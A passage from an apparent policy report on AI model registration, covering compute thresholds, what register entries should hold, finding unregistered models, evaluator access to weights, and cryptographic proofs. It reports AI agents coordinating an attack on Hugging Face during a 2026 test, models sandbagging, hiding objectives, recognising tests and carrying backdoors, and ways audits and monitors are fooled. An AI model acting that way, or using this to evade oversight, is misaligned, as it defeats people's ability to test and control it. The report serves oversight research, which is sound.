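The line becomes less reliable when developers use distillation, in which a smaller "student" model is trained on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Training a student with 10 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes only 6 × 10²³ operations, a twentieth of the first model's total, but the student may gain much of the teacher's ability. It is also hard to decide whether to count the teacher's operations. If the 100-billion-parameter model generates all 10 trillion tokens, at about two operations per parameter per token, that takes another 2 × 10²⁴ operations. Counting them would more than quadruple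 the student's total, though it would still be under both lines.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026). The student model in the example would cost about $800,000 at $2 a chip-hour, so it would have fallen outside that clause too. Mondaq's summary of the final definition mentions only the threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

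A different problem is whether to count later training towards a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that when legislators first proposed these thresholds, people usually assumed that about 99 per cent of the computing went into the initial training, in which a model learns to predict text. By 2025, observers put the share of later training at 10 to 20 per cent, with further growth likely. If the initial training takes 8.5 × 10²⁴ operations and later training makes up a fifth of the total, the total is about 1.06 × 10²⁵, and the model crosses the EU's threshold only if the later training counts. McKernon and colleagues would count it, but somebody still has to decide whether to include failed experiments or work repeated after a crash.

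Training methods also improve. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability was halving every eight or nine months. If it halved every eight months, a developer could match the 100-billion-parameter model two years later with an eighth of the computing, or 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations. Cheaper chips also let more companies exceed a fixed computing threshold. The register could therefore fill up with ordinary models while missing dangerous ones that needed less computing to train.

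Regulators can revise the training-compute threshold, but Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that this will be enough. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, did better on many tasks when it had longer to work on a question, and the threshold doesn't count that extra computing because it happens after training. They also worry that states will count training compute differently, and that developers will design models to stay just under the threshold.

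These faults are serious in a measure of danger, but they matter less if the threshold only decides who has to register, because developers can at least tell in advance whether they meet it. Adding a spending test would also cover a large company whose newest models were small.

### What an entry should contain

Once a developer is on the list, each field in a model's entry should help an official decide something. McKernon and colleagues propose leaving out anything that doesn't serve one of the register's purposes, which reduces both the paperwork and the damage from a leak. A useful entry might look like this:

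| Field | What the developer states | What an official could decide with it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | General design, types of layer, kinds of input and output | How to interpret the size and computing figures, and which tests suit the model |
| Size | Total parameters, and how many are active at once | Whether a threshold applies, and how much hardware a thief would need |
| Compute | Operations used in all stages of training | Whether a threshold applies, and whether the figure fits the developer's hardware |
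| Data | Number of tokens and broad types, such as text or genetic sequences | Whether to bring in a specialist, for instance in biology |
| Evaluations | Tests, methods and results, including successful attacks on the safeguards | Whether the government should run its own tests, and which ones |
| Safeguards | How the developer prevents, detects and responds to misuse | Whether to ask for changes before more people get access |
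| Security of weights | Who can reach the file, and what protects it | Whether the protection is good enough for what the model can do |
| Internal use | The tasks the model performs, and how closely people supervise it | Whether to inspect a model that the public can't use |

McKernon and colleagues would allow errors of 10 per cent in the parameter count and the computing figure, and 5 per cent in the amount of data. Officials can also check these three numbers against one another. If a developer reports 100 billion parameters, 20 trillion tokens and 4 × 10²⁵ operations, the computing figure is more than three times what the formula predicts. The developer may have a good explanation, such as a lot of later training, or it may have used the remaining operations on something it hasn't declared. The check takes very little effort, but it won't catch a developer that invents three consistent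 figures.

Architecture is harder to describe. The description should let an expert tell the model from similar ones without revealing enough to copy it. Developers have a reason to be vague, and McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that regulators would struggle to tell whether a description was accurate.

The evaluations field has a more important gap. McKernon and colleagues wouldn't require any particular test, so developers would report only the tests they had chosen to run. A company that never looked for a dangerous ability would have nothing to report about it. Developers should therefore also list the major risks they did not test for. They could do this easily, and officials would then know where to look first.

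For safeguards, officials need to know what the developer watches for after release and what result would make it act. McKernon and colleagues would ask for these triggers and the planned response to each. "We suspend an account after a confirmed attempt to build malware" is more useful to an official than "We monitor for misuse" because it describes something an inspector could check.

The registry should have a separate field for security because theft of a model's weights can make every other safeguard irrelevant. If officials know that a model is unusually good at cyberattacks and that several hundred employees can copy its weights, they have a reason to call the company immediately.

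Internal use is the newest of these fields and has probably gained the most in importance. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes questions about models that do privileged work for their developers, such as AI research, evaluating other models or writing training data. The questions would cover whether a model typically works for seconds, minutes, hours or days without human direction, what share of the developer's changes to frontier training a human expert reviews, and how much of the company's internal computing goes to running these models.

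The answers matter because a model with hidden faults could pass them on to its successor, by tampering with safety research or contaminating the successor's training data. An official who learns that a model works unsupervised for days on training the next one has a strong case for an inspection, even if customers will never use that model.

### Before training, before internal use or before release

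McKernon and colleagues would set the registration deadline just before public release, when the developer knows how much computing it used and has its test results. An earlier deadline would bring in many experimental models that are never released, with less reliable information about each. They recognise that a model can cause harm before release, and suggest that governments should eventually look at development too, as they do with nuclear plants and with drugs, which companies must register before clinical trials begin.

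An incident in July 2026 strengthened the case for an earlier deadline. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) recounts that OpenAI was testing agents' cyber abilities with the usual safeguards switched off. Most of the agents were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI had never released. The agents found a way to communicate, got access to the internet and coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If developers had to register models only by the time of release, the register would have had no entry for that model. An entry wouldn't have stopped the attack, but officials would have known that the model existed and whom to contact.

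Registering before training gives the longest warning. The US Commerce Department proposed something similar in September 2024, according to McKernon and colleagues, with quarterly reports that would have included activities planned for the next six months. But a company that hasn't begun training can report only its plans for the model's size, data and computing, because it has no results yet.

Developers could instead fill in the entry in stages. Before training, they would send a short notice giving the computing they plan to use and a contact. Before the model begins to act on other software, they would add details of its safeguards and security, along with early test results. They would complete the entry before release. It would be safer for the second deadline to also cover any test in which a model can run code or use a network. The model that attacked Hugging Face was undergoing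 a test, so a deadline tied to ordinary internal work might have come too late.

### When a changed model needs a new entry

McKernon and colleagues propose grouping models into families. A developer could report a new version by name alone, unless it exceeded the family's most capable version by about 20 per cent in size, computing, training data or a dangerous ability. A version released more than two years after the family's first registration would have to start a new family.

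For the model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, the 20 per cent threshold is 1.44 × 10²⁵, so a version at 1.3 × 10²⁵ would need only a name. If officials always compare a new version with the one just before it, a developer could double the total through five successive increases of 15 per cent (1.15⁵ ≈ 2.01) without any single step reaching 20 per cent. Comparing each version with the last one that had a full entry would close this loophole.

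Small changes can also matter a great deal. Further training may take very little computing and still change how a model behaves, and a company can remove a safeguard or give more employees access without changing the weights. Twice-yearly updates would record such changes, but perhaps five months late.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think it is a mistake to try to define a "new" model. They would instead have companies report at regular intervals on new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in any of their systems, and report immediately when they make a major decision that is likely to increase capability or risk substantially. These duties would apply whatever the company called the result. This handles small but dangerous changes better than a percentage threshold can, but it leaves the company to judge which decisions are major. A register would therefore do well to use both a percentage threshold,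 which developers can't argue with, and a duty to report important changes that fall below it.

### What the public sees and what regulators share

McKernon and colleagues would let the public look up only whether a company had registered a model, and let approved government staff see the rest. Published test results might show criminals how to misuse a model, and details of its size and methods might help competitors. Governments also sometimes fail to protect secrets, and McKernon and colleagues cite the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, which affected 22.1 million records. For similar reasons, they would not collect detailed information about where a company keeps its hardware.

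Publishing more can help outsiders spot mistakes. A researcher who has used a model every day for a month may notice that its published safeguards don't work, which a busy official might never discover. New York compromises by letting developers redact what they publish. According to JD Supra, the first version of the RAISE Act allowed redactions to protect the privacy of employees and customers, among other things. Readers can't tell whether a redaction hides a genuine secret or an embarrassment, so the regulator needs to see the full document.

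In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) divide information by who can use it. Only governments would receive details of how companies build and deploy their systems. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all see reports on risks, accidents and safeguards, but a developer would have to contribute its own reports before it could read anyone else's. Companies would therefore get something in return for joining, which few registers offer. The categories overlap, because a new way of making a model follow instructions may be both a safety measure and a commercial advantage. Kolt and colleagues don't offer a precise rule for separating the two.

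Regulators may also want to share reports with one another. Narayan proposes that New York, whose AI office is part of its Department of Financial Services, send confidential safety reports to other states through an existing platform for financial regulators. He thinks the state could do this without new legislation. California and Illinois could then learn about risks inside a company from a report New York had already obtained, and so might a state with no AI law of its own.

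The disadvantage is that the information is only as safe as the least careful state that receives it. Public records laws also differ between states, so a journalist might be able to get a report from another state that New York can keep secret. New York could reduce the risk by routinely sharing warnings and summaries, and sharing full reports only when another state has a particular reason to ask.

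A federal system could eventually reduce the duplication. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) notes that California, New York and Illinois already let developers meet some state duties by complying with qualifying federal standards that are substantially equivalent. The states would then need assurance that they could still see reports filed with the federal government.

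### Finding an unregistered model

Missing entries are easiest to find for models that are on sale. McKernon and colleagues propose giving each model a unique identifier and its developer a digital certificate, somewhat like the padlock that browsers show for secure websites, so that business customers can check for an entry. They also propose fining customers that don't check. These measures wouldn't help find models that developers never sell.

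To find those, officials can look for the hardware. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* proposes a system for detecting undeclared training on large numbers of specialised AI chips. (Chinchilla was a language model from DeepMind.) It works roughly as follows:

1. Officials track chips from the factory onwards, so that they know who owns every large collection.
2. Each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the weights in its memory.
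3. The owner keeps records of its training runs that can explain those fingerprints.
4. Inspectors read the records on a random sample of chips and ask the owner to account for what they find.

The inspectors can keep a fingerprint of the weights, which doesn't reveal them, instead of the weights themselves. They still need a way to confirm that a declared computation took place, which is a separate technical problem.

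The underlying accounting is simple. Inspectors start with what the known chips could have done, subtract the declared work, and ask about the rest. Suppose a company owns 20,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

- total capacity: 20,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 million ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations
- training a registered model: 3.0 × 10²⁵
- serving customers: 1.3 × 10²⁵
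- smaller experiments: 0.5 × 10²⁵
- unexplained remainder: 6.2 − 4.8 = 1.4 × 10²⁵

The remainder is enough to train the model with 100 billion parameters, which needs 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, but it doesn't prove that such a model exists. If breakdowns or inefficient software kept the chips to an average of 3.5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, total capacity was only about 5.4 × 10²⁵ and the remainder about 0.6 × 10²⁵, too little to train that model. A small error in estimating the chips' average speed can therefore create or remove a suspicion. A company could also spread secret training over several quarters so that no single quarter's remainder looked suspicious.

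Records kept on the chips could help an inspector find the hidden model. Training it in 90 days would occupy about 3,900 of the 20,000 chips. If each of those chips kept a record of the training, an inspector who checked 22 of the 20,000 at random would have about a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one such record. To avoid detection reliably, the company would have to tamper with thousands of chips, which would take far longer than falsifying a spreadsheet.

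Chips that officials don't know about are a much bigger problem. Fewer than 1,000 of them, running for a year, could train the same model. The distilled student, which takes 6 × 10²³ operations to train, would need about 50. Tracking chips can find a hidden training run on the scale of a large data centre, but it has little chance of finding every small model distilled from a large one.

Cloud companies can help find missing entries, because they know who rents their chips and for how long. McKernon and colleagues would have developers name their cloud providers in the register. If the providers also reported their largest customers, officials could compare those reports with the register and notice a customer with thousands of chips and no entry. A customer could avoid detection by dividing the work among several providers, or by renting in a country that doesn't share reports. Providers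 may also be unable to tell training from other heavy computing. Some of the largest developers own their data centres, so they would be reporting on themselves.

Employees may know things that hardware records can't show. An engineer can report a secret model that fits on 50 chips, or explain that a supposed customer service workload was a training run. But a company can restrict a secret project to a few loyal people, and even employees with legal protection, as in California, may fear for their careers or shares. So if nobody comes forward, officials can't conclude that there is nothing to report.

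Confidentiality also makes whistleblowing harder, since an employee who has never seen the company's entry can't know that a model is missing from it. A simple fix would be to require each company to show its staff the list of models it has declared.

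## What does access to the weights reveal that lighter access misses?

A register entry contains the developer's own account of a model, and checking that account usually requires examining the model itself. What evaluators find depends partly on what the developer lets them do with the model. Evaluators who could retrain a model have recovered dangerous knowledge that questioning alone didn't reveal. The evidence that deeper access exposes deliberately hidden behaviour is more mixed. In one British experiment, auditors who held the weights of five models still misjudged most of the five. Almost none of the benefits in these experiments depended on the evaluator keeping a copy of the weights.

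### What each level of access adds

Suppose a developer claims that its model can't help anyone make a biological weapon. An evaluator who only reads documents will see the developer's test results, perhaps a score no better than guessing on a set of biology questions. A good evaluator might notice that the developer tried only one way of asking the questions. But if the developer misreported the score, the documents may not show it.

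With query access, the evaluator can ask its own questions. If the model refuses to answer, that is good evidence about how the product behaves. But it doesn't support the developer's claim that the model lacks the information, because a model that has the information can refuse in the same way.

The developer can remove this ambiguity by providing a version without refusal training and switching off the filters around it. If this version answers correctly, the claim is false. Poor answers make the claim more plausible but don't prove it, because the evaluator may have asked in the wrong way or the model may be deliberately underperforming.

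Many models now write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they answer. An evaluator who can read it might find the right answer worked out there but a wrong one given at the end, or a remark that the question looks like a test. Incriminating reasoning is stronger evidence than innocent reasoning, because the chain of thought may not include everything that affects the answer.

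Fine-tuning helps show whether an ability is missing or merely suppressed. If training on a few dozen examples raises a model's score on a biology test from chance level to a high score, the model almost certainly had most of the knowledge already, since a few dozen examples can't teach a whole field.

Access to the model's internal activity allows more direct tests. As a model processes an input, each layer produces intermediate numbers called activations, which change with the input while the weights stay the same. Evaluators can train a probe, a small program that looks for a pattern in the activations, such as one that tends to accompany lying. They can also alter the activations and see how the model's behaviour changes. Gradients, which measure how small changes to an input would affect the output, help them search for prompts that defeat the safeguards.

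Even a limited view of the internals helps with rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who samples 1,000 answers has less than a 10 per cent chance of seeing it:

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer to one in 10,000 requests of a certain kind. A company that handles ten million such requests a day would give that answer about 1,000 times a day, so it would be serious for an evaluator to miss it. If the developer shares the model's next-word probabilities, the evaluator can multiply the probabilities of the words in that exact answer to calculate how likely it is, without waiting for it to appear.

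Charnock and colleagues set out three levels of access and information, which they match to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. At the lowest level, evaluators get basic documents, can query the model, and have access to a version without safeguards and to the raw reasoning. The middle level adds fine-tuning and next-word probabilities. At the highest level, evaluators also see the model's full internal activity and the developer's complete internal test reports, and can design their own forms of training.

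Practice has lagged well behind this scheme. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) reported that outside auditors generally had only black-box access to models before release. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on closed models. Outside evaluators also had only about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the code treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. A week is enough to run existing tests but seldom enough to design new ones, so deeper access might not have helped them much.

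### The case against relying on queries

The argument that queries are not enough goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). At the time, outside audits of the leading private models had mostly been black-box. In 2021, Google told the EU that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. The paper calls this claim unsubstantiated.

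The main objection to relying on queries alone is that a model has too many possible inputs to test. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 10¹⁰⁰ different inputs of only 20 tokens. A finite number of queries can therefore prove that a fault exists but can't rule one out. Evaluators have to guess which inputs matter, and they will tend to miss failures they haven't imagined. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

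Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. With queries, the auditor can compare the model's answers to users who claim to be conservative with its answers to users who claim to be liberal. With access to activations, the auditor can test whether any probe can tell the two kinds of user apart. If none can, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. This would be better evidence than finding similar answers across a few hundred conversations, though the auditor might have built a bad probe.

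Attackers can also benefit from white-box methods when evaluators can't. Casper and colleagues note that people found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using full access to open models, then trying the attacks on the closed ones. It seems unwise to give the official evaluator weaker methods than a competent attacker has.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Query results reflect how the system would behave in practice, and the same test works on models with very different designs. These advantages matter because evidence from activations depends on an interpretation that may be wrong. But defending black-box access as a minimum leaves open when an auditor needs more. Opinion has since moved towards Casper and colleagues. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research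 Priorities* (2026) describes a "solidified academic consensus" that deeper access to models and organisations allows more outside scrutiny.

None of this is a case for handing over the weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto" white-box access, in which an auditor can run any process on the model but can't copy its parameters. That access is enough for all ten techniques they list for testing the model itself, which range from ordinary test sets to fine-tuning and the study of internal mechanisms. The only item on their list that requires more access is copying the parameters.

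### Retraining a model to find out what it knows

The clearest evidence for deeper access comes from Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied eight methods of "unlearning" to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge, in this case biology with potentially dangerous uses. They tested 65 models, made up of several versions from each method and one that other researchers had published.

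The researchers then tried to recover the knowledge. Five of their attacks changed only the prompt, as someone with query access could. Six more altered the weights or activations, which they call tampering.

The original model correctly answered 70 per cent of a set of multiple-choice biology questions. The best unlearning method, judged by how much it removed without damaging other abilities, reduced this to 26 per cent, about the score expected from guessing among four answers. The most effective prompt attack raised the score to only 28 per cent, so an evaluator limited to queries could reasonably have concluded that the knowledge had gone. Tampering raised it to 66 per cent.

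On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also supplied a prompt attack that most of the researchers hadn't seen. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 of the models. One unlearning method resisted tampering fairly well, but it also impaired the model's ability to write fluently.

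The fine-tuning probably revealed biology the models already knew rather than teaching it to them, even though some of the training examples came from biology papers. It used only 128 examples and 16 training steps at most, and for six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points.

The higher score, measured after tampering, is the relevant one if a developer plans to publish the weights or a thief might steal them, because other people will then be able to retrain the model. Customers who can only send prompts to a closed model can't retrain it, so for them the score probably overstates the immediate danger. It is still useful as a cautious estimate of what a cleverer prompt might achieve. All the models in the experiment came from one small original, and much larger models may behave differently.

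### Looking for something the developer hasn't declared

Che and colleagues knew what they were looking for, but an overseer often won't know. Researchers study this problem with auditing games, in which one team gives a model a hidden trait and other people try to identify it.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a game in which teams tried to find a model's hidden objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective, which involved exploiting flaws in how training rewarded the model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) adds that a team with the weights and the training data succeeded, while the team limited to an API did not.

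The successful team had the training data as well as the weights, so the weights may not explain its success. Searching the data might have been enough, because someone reading the material that teaches a model an objective can spot the objective there. Neither account separates the effect of the weights from the effect of the data. A cleaner comparison would give one team only the weights and another the training data with query access. The weights file doesn't include the training data, so a law that required developers to hand over only the weights would give the overseer less than the successful team had.

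AuditBench gives some idea of how well auditors do without the training data. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of a larger Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. The auditor, an AI agent based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses.

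The agent found the behaviour 35.5 per cent of the time with ordinary conversation alone, and 58.0 per cent of the time with the best black-box tool, in which another AI model wrote many varied passages for the target to continue. Tools that used the model's internals did worse. They raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by nearly 4 points on those with the most effective training against confessing.

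The agent did worse with more information partly because it followed false leads. One white-box tool altered models' activations to make their answers more honest. The altered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3 per cent.

This is evidence that deeper access doesn't always help, but it has limits. A skilled human might have made better use of the internals than a fairly small AI model did. The best black-box tools also needed more than a normal chat window, because the evaluator had to make the target continue raw text or begin its reply with chosen words. A developer might have to build a special interface for that, but wouldn't have to give access to the weights.

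### A game with human auditors

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested human auditors at the UK AI Security Institute. Sandbagging, which means concealing an ability during a test, matters to regulators because a model that hides a dangerous ability might not get the safeguards it needs. The auditors received five models, two of which sandbagged on at least one test.

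The auditors had the weights throughout, but the rules restricted what they could do with them. For the first 160 person-hours they could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes on the activations. They then had another 80 person-hours in which they could also fine-tune the models. Their confidence that each model was sandbagging changed as follows:

| Model | What it was doing | Confidence before fine-tuning | Confidence after |
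|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Not sandbagging | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Not sandbagging | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Not sandbagging | 95% | 95% |

They classified one model correctly before fine-tuning and two afterwards. Coin tosses would have averaged 2.5 correct. At the end of the first stage they wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Cedar was sandbagging more widely than any other model. They were most suspicious of Yew, a small, harmless model with extra layers that did nothing. Its apparent size led them to expect more of it, so its ordinary mistakes looked deliberate.

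White-box access had produced a good clue about Cedar. Deception probes gave it high scores on many tests, but the auditors didn't trust the probes, partly because they also reacted to harmless habits in other models, such as using double negatives. Fine-tuning gave more persuasive evidence, since Cedar improved sharply on several tests after training on a single correct worked answer.

The same method would probably have caught Oak, but the auditors ran out of time to try it. When the researchers applied it after the game, Oak's score on the relevant test rose by about 35 percentage points. The method also gave false alarms, since it raised Baobab's score on a set of difficult science questions by 10 points even though Baobab had not been deliberately underperforming.

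Fine-tuning was therefore better at bringing out hidden ability than at proving that a model had hidden it. That may be enough for an overseer who mainly wants to know what a model can do, because a model that scores dangerously high after fine-tuning needs strong safeguards whether or not it was sandbagging. One team and five models are far too few to estimate how often auditors would succeed, but the game shows that having the weights doesn't make up for a shortage of time or reliable methods.

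### How much of the inside an auditor needs to see

Goyal and colleagues measured the value of access more systematically by varying the level of access, the amount of data and the size of the auditor's program. In one experiment, the program had to tell apart lies and honest replies written by four open language models. Its score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

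The program scored 0.90 on average with 3,000 transcripts but no access to the model's hidden layers. It scored 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and the activations from one layer near the output. With 3,000 transcripts and that one layer, it reached 0.98, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. On this evidence, a developer could provide most of the benefit by letting the auditor see a small part of the model's activity.

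These figures are for the kind of lie the researchers had trained the program on. With full access, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on other kinds. For one kind, the results on two of the models were no better than guessing, and seeing more of the internals made the results worse. An overseer won't usually know in advance how a model might lie, so it should probably expect something closer to 0.67.

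For some claims, internal access hardly matters. Goyal and colleagues also asked how accurately an auditor could estimate the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Collecting more of the model's answers helped much more than looking inside the model, because the difference is a property of the answers. An overseer checking this kind of fairness should ask for more queries before asking for the weights.

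### Models that recognise tests

If a model can tell that it is being tested and behaves better as a result, a good test result may not show how it behaves with customers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment, or whether it would act as its developer intended. The evaluator no longer considered its own results reliable because the model had so often mentioned that it might be in a test.

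Reading the model's reasoning was enough to reveal the problem in that case, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The frontier models in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) very rarely voiced suspicion that they were being tested, and the researchers treated that rate as a lower bound on how often the models suspected it. Research cited in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) suggests that learning about evaluations in training may make models behave more safely even when they write nothing about being tested.

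Evaluators with white-box access can use probes to examine a model's activations. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reports that probes can distinguish test-like from deployment-like contexts. Evaluators can also alter the activations to suppress the model's awareness of being tested, then repeat the test. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model became more likely to misbehave in some staged scenarios. An evaluator limited to queries could have made the scenarios more realistic, but couldn't have changed the model's internal response to them.

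This kind of result is best treated as a warning, because the effects vary in size and even direction between models, and altering activations might produce behaviour that customers would never see. Comparing test results with records of real use would be a good check, but those records belong to the company and aren't in the weights.

### What the weights do not contain

A product also includes the software around the model. Filters may block dangerous requests before they reach the model, and other software may let the model browse the web, run code or work through a long task. Charnock and colleagues note that this software can significantly change performance even when the model stays the same. An overseer who ran only a copy of the weights could therefore underestimate what the product can do, or overestimate how easily the public could misuse it.

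The weights can't show why the developer made particular choices in training, or whether somebody ignored a warning. Casper and colleagues call access to this kind of information "outside-the-box" access, and argue that auditors need it to trace a fault to the decision that caused it.

Training records also help in the search for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours planted to appear only in response to a particular trigger. *AI Integrity* (2026) considers black-box tests unlikely to find even basic backdoors, and recommends combining white-box tests with audits of the training data. Even this can't provide certainty. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that, for some kinds of model and under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can feasibly detect certain backdoors even with the weights and the training data.

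The weights also don't record what a model has done, since ordinary use doesn't change them. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on what Goyal and colleagues describe as the only outside investigation. They couldn't query the main model involved, which hampered their work. But even a complete copy of it wouldn't have contained the messages the agents had sent one another, so the researchers needed the company's records to reconstruct the attack.

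According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most outside evaluations haven't included access to developers' live internal systems, which makes it hard to judge whether the developers' safeguards and practices are adequate. Handing over the weights wouldn't provide that access.

### Which claims need which access

The researchers in most of these experiments had copies of the weights because they worked with open models. But the same tests would work on a machine that the developer controls.

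A copy of the weights makes the overseer less dependent on the developer. An evaluator who sends questions to a company's server has to trust that the answers come from the declared model. Goyal and colleagues tested how easily an auditor could detect a dishonest developer that answered one question with the model's response to another. The tests used small classifiers, which are much simpler than language models. An auditor who saw only the final prediction did no better than guessing. Access to the model's internals raised the average score to about 0.69, which is still not reassuring. An overseer that runs its own copy doesn't have to trust the developer about where the test answers come from, but it does need to confirm that the copy matches the model customers use.

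A copy of the weights can also help when the test questions are secret, or when the overseer wants to retest the model after the developer has withdrawn it. Inspection on the developer's premises or a technical proof may provide some of the same assurance. The table lists common claims and the lightest access likely to give useful evidence about each.

| Claim | Lightest access likely to help | What may remain uncertain | Is a copy necessary? |
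|---|---|---|---|
| The product refuses dangerous requests | Many queries to the finished product | Its response to prompts nobody tried | No |
| The model's average predictions are similar for two groups | Many queries | Groups and situations outside the sample | No |
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | Fine-tuning, on a version without safeguards | Whether better training would bring out more | No; fine-tuning on the developer's system is enough |
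| The model isn't sandbagging | Fine-tuning on correct answers, with probes as extra evidence | Honest models may improve too | No; white-box access is enough |
| The model behaves in use as it does in tests | Its reasoning and activations, with records of real use | Awareness that the probes miss | No; white-box access and records are enough |
| Nobody has planted a hidden behaviour | White-box access and the training data | Some planted behaviour is infeasible to detect | No; a copy doesn't remove the doubt |
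| Training used the stated data and computing power | Training records | Whether the records are complete | No; a copy adds little |
| The company protects and supervises the model properly | Access to its systems, records and staff | Whether practices change after the visit | No; a copy doesn't help |
| The answers in a test come from the registered model | White-box access and a fingerprint of the weights | Whether customers use the same version | Not always, but a copy prevents substitution during the test |
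| The model passes tests that the developer mustn't see | A system that the developer can't monitor | The same doubts as in any other test | A copy, or a sealed installation that the developer has approved |
| An overseer can test the same version years later | A preserved version of the model | Whether the software to run it still works | Yes, but the developer could be the one to keep it |

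## Can a developer prove facts about a model without disclosing its weights?

A developer can prove a few narrow facts. It can show that a file is the one it registered. In a small pilot in 2026, Google let outside groups run secret test questions on one of its models without either side seeing the other's material. It is harder to prove how a company trained a model, or which model its customers are getting. All of these proofs rest on assumptions they don't establish, such as that the test was a good one.

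### Fixing which file is meant

The simplest proof uses a hash, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common method, produces a fingerprint of 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing "hello" to "Hello" changes the start of its fingerprint from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown file of weights from its fingerprint, or to make a second file with the same fingerprint.

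For a model with one trillion weights in a 2-terabyte file, a registration scheme could use hashes as follows:

1. The developer finishes training and hashes the file. At 1 gigabyte a second, this takes 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes.
2. It files the 64 characters with the register. This is the commitment.
3. Before a test, the testing machine hashes the file it has loaded, and the evaluator compares the result with the register.
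4. When the model goes into service, the developer's servers hash the file they load, and the overseer compares again.

If all the hashes match, the developer has registered, tested and deployed the same file. The register holds only a 32-byte hash for each model, so stealing the whole register would not reveal any weights.

If the developer changes even one weight in a trillion by the smallest possible amount, the new hash bears no resemblance to the old one. Fine-tuning also produces a new hash, and so does compression, which companies use to make models cheaper to run. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, for example, cuts the file to about a quarter of its size. The overseer can't tell from two different hashes whether the developer has compressed the model or trained it to write malware.

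Developers often modify a model between outside testing and release, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scher and Thiergart suggest a secure audit trail, a signed history of every change. An overseer could then confirm that the released version came from the tested one with only a few changes.

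Even when the hashes match, the overseer can't tell from them how the model behaves, such as whether it helps people make nerve agents. The developer could also send the registered hash no matter which file its machines had loaded. To rule this out, the overseer needs the hash to come from something the developer doesn't control.

### Signed results from an enclave

A secure enclave can provide that hash, because the machine's owner can't see or change what happens inside the enclave. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explain how this works in *Double Blind Evals*. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to produce a signing key. The manufacturer also publishes certificates, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds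 in memory.

A signed test result depends on a chain of evidence:

- The manufacturer's certificate shows that the chip is genuine.
- The chip's signature covers hashes of all the software it has loaded, from the lowest layer up to the test program.
- That software hashes the weights and the test questions as they arrive.
- After the test, the enclave signs a record that ties those hashes to the score.

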